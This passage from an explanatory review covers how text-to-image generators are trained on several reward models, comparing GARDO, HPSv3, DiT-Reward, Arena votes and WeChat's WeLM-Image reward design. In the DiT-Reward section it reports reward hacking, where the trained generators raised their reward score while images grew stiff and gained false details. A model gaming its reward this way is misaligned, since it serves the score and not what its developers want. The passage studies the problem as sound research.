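GARDO scored nearly as high as the unpenalised runs on the trained reward and avoided most of their losses on other measures. In the OCR run, it avoided nearly all of these losses. In the GenEval run, HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27. The ordinary penalty raised HPSv3 but lost more than 40 per cent of the GenEval gain.

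He and colleagues also trained on a weighted sum of 80 per cent OCR, 10 per cent aesthetic score and 10 per cent ImageReward. The OCR score rose more slowly than with GARDO. They show only the OCR curve for this comparison, so we can't tell from it which method made better images.

The accuracy of the two extra rewards limits the check. In the UCLA test, ImageReward scored the clean image higher more often than any other existing reward did, but the aesthetic predictor usually scored the faulty one higher. An image with a structural fault could therefore score well on all three rewards and escape the penalty.

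### What do held-out metrics and human judges add?

A held-out metric can reveal damage that the training reward misses, as HPSv3 did in the unpenalised GenEval run. But the metric is weaker evidence if it resembles a reward used in training. GARDO's tables list the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen, although GARDO uses both in deciding which images to penalise. PickScore, HPSv3 and the CLIP score are more independent tests of that method.

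AI judges don't always agree with one another either. In the Arena experiments, Gemini gave the final model a higher win rate when the preference reward was Arena-RM (66.0 per cent) than when it was PickScore (62.6). GPT-5.4 gave it a higher win rate with PickScore (62.3 per cent) than with Arena-RM (57.2). Both judges still preferred the trained models to the original.

At least two multi-reward studies asked people to judge the images. In Ba and colleagues' study, judges preferred images from the optimal transport method to those from a weighted sum of four rewards nearly 80 per cent of the time, and preferred them to the original model's images slightly less often. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these two results, predicts that judges would prefer the weighted sum's images to the original model's about 45 per cent of the time.

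That estimate is rough. If each comparison rests on 93 verdicts, as the percentages suggest, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 62 per cent. Still, there is no sign that people preferred the weighted sum to the original, even though it raised six of the seven average scores that Ba and colleagues measured, including all four used in training. The scores came from a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

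The Arena researchers put their models on the public website, where people voted without knowing which model made each picture. The votes give each model an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 (±14) to 1,202 (±13), a 69-point gain that corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent. These votes are the stronger human evidence that training on several rewards can improve pictures, though each setting was trained only once.

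An overall vote doesn't show whether every quality improved. The Arena researchers found that further training could badly damage Ideogram 4's lettering, so they added an OCR reward to all of the model's runs. People voting on landscapes and portraits would rarely notice such damage. Researchers can use separate scores to help locate a loss and human judgements to help decide whether it matters.

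### Is one broad reward model enough?

A reward model that captured everything people want would remove the need to combine several. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to make human preference scores broader in *HPSv3*. They collected 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million images, including real photographs and pictures from newer generators. Most of the new pairs were each judged by 9 to 19 people. HPSv3 is built on a 7-billion-parameter model that processes both images and text, and it predicts both a score and its uncertainty.

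When Ma, Shui and colleagues ranked 11 image generators, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP. HPSv3 therefore seems a better measure than its predecessors. Their user study tested it for choosing among images already generated, which is less demanding of a reward model than training, because training can push a generator towards unusual images that score highly by mistake.

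Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, ran the harder test. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO on HPSv3 alone and on their own reward model, which reuses the internal layers of the image generator. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data. Two AI judges scored images from 18 checkpoints:

| Model | Average GPT-5 score | Average Gemini 3 Flash score |
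|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

Training on HPSv3 made the images slightly worse on average according to GPT-5's scores, but slightly better according to Gemini's. Training on DiT-Reward improved both averages, but the DiT-Reward score kept rising after the GPT-5 and Gemini scores had peaked. Reward hacking became visible in both runs at around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and false details accumulated.

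Other faults differed between the two rewards. Training on HPSv3 exaggerated saturation and contrast, while training on DiT-Reward could produce muted colours, stray faces and a weaker match to the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward models' different architectures and earlier training explain this. If so, two broad rewards might correct some of each other's errors even when both were trained on the same human choices, though the team didn't train a generator on both together.

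In the Arena results, a broader preference reward raised the win rate but did not replace separate checks on what the prompt asked for. With the two checklists in place, the win rate rose from 53.7 per cent when the researchers trained the preference model on about 10,000 pairs to 64.2 per cent when they used the full set, which had millions more votes. Arena-RM, trained on the full set, won only 50.7 per cent without the checklists, while the older PickScore won 58.1 per cent with them.

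### How recent systems choose their rewards

Developers still train recent systems on several rewards. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) uses HPS version 2 and UnifiedReward to score image quality, a text reader to score lettering, and an object detector to score how well images follow the prompt.

*WeLM-Image* (2026), a November report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes a more specialised set. The team trained four separate reward models for its image generator:

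| Reward | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | A list of criteria written before training, such as objects, counts, positions and style |
| Aesthetics | Composition, lighting, colour and texture, with a separate detector for deformed shapes |
| Text rendering | Wrong, illegible or malformed characters, and any text where the prompt rules it out |
| Naturalness | Plastic-looking surfaces, repeated patterns and implausibly even lighting |

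Several of these checks target faults that general rewards miss. The team built the deformation detector because general image-reading models were poor at recognising malformed structures, a weakness consistent with the UCLA test result. The rule about unwanted text covers a fault that ordinary OCR tests miss.

The team normalises each reward separately, as in *GDPO*, and weights it by prompt type. Text rendering counts for more on typography prompts, and aesthetics and deformation count for more on portraits. This removes some unnecessary conflicts, but the developers still have to decide how much each quality matters for each type.

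For image editing, one score limits the others. If $r_P$ measures whether the model followed the instruction, $r_C$ whether it preserved the rest of the picture and $r_Q$ the visual quality, the reward is

$$r = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q) .$$

A model that returns the original photograph unchanged might score 1 on preservation and quality, but its total reward is 0 if $r_P = 0$. With an ordinary weighted sum, it would still be rewarded for preservation and quality.

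The team trains generation and editing separately and then distils both into one model. That model does well on several public benchmarks, but the team reports no training run that leaves out one of the four rewards, so it is unclear how much each contributes.
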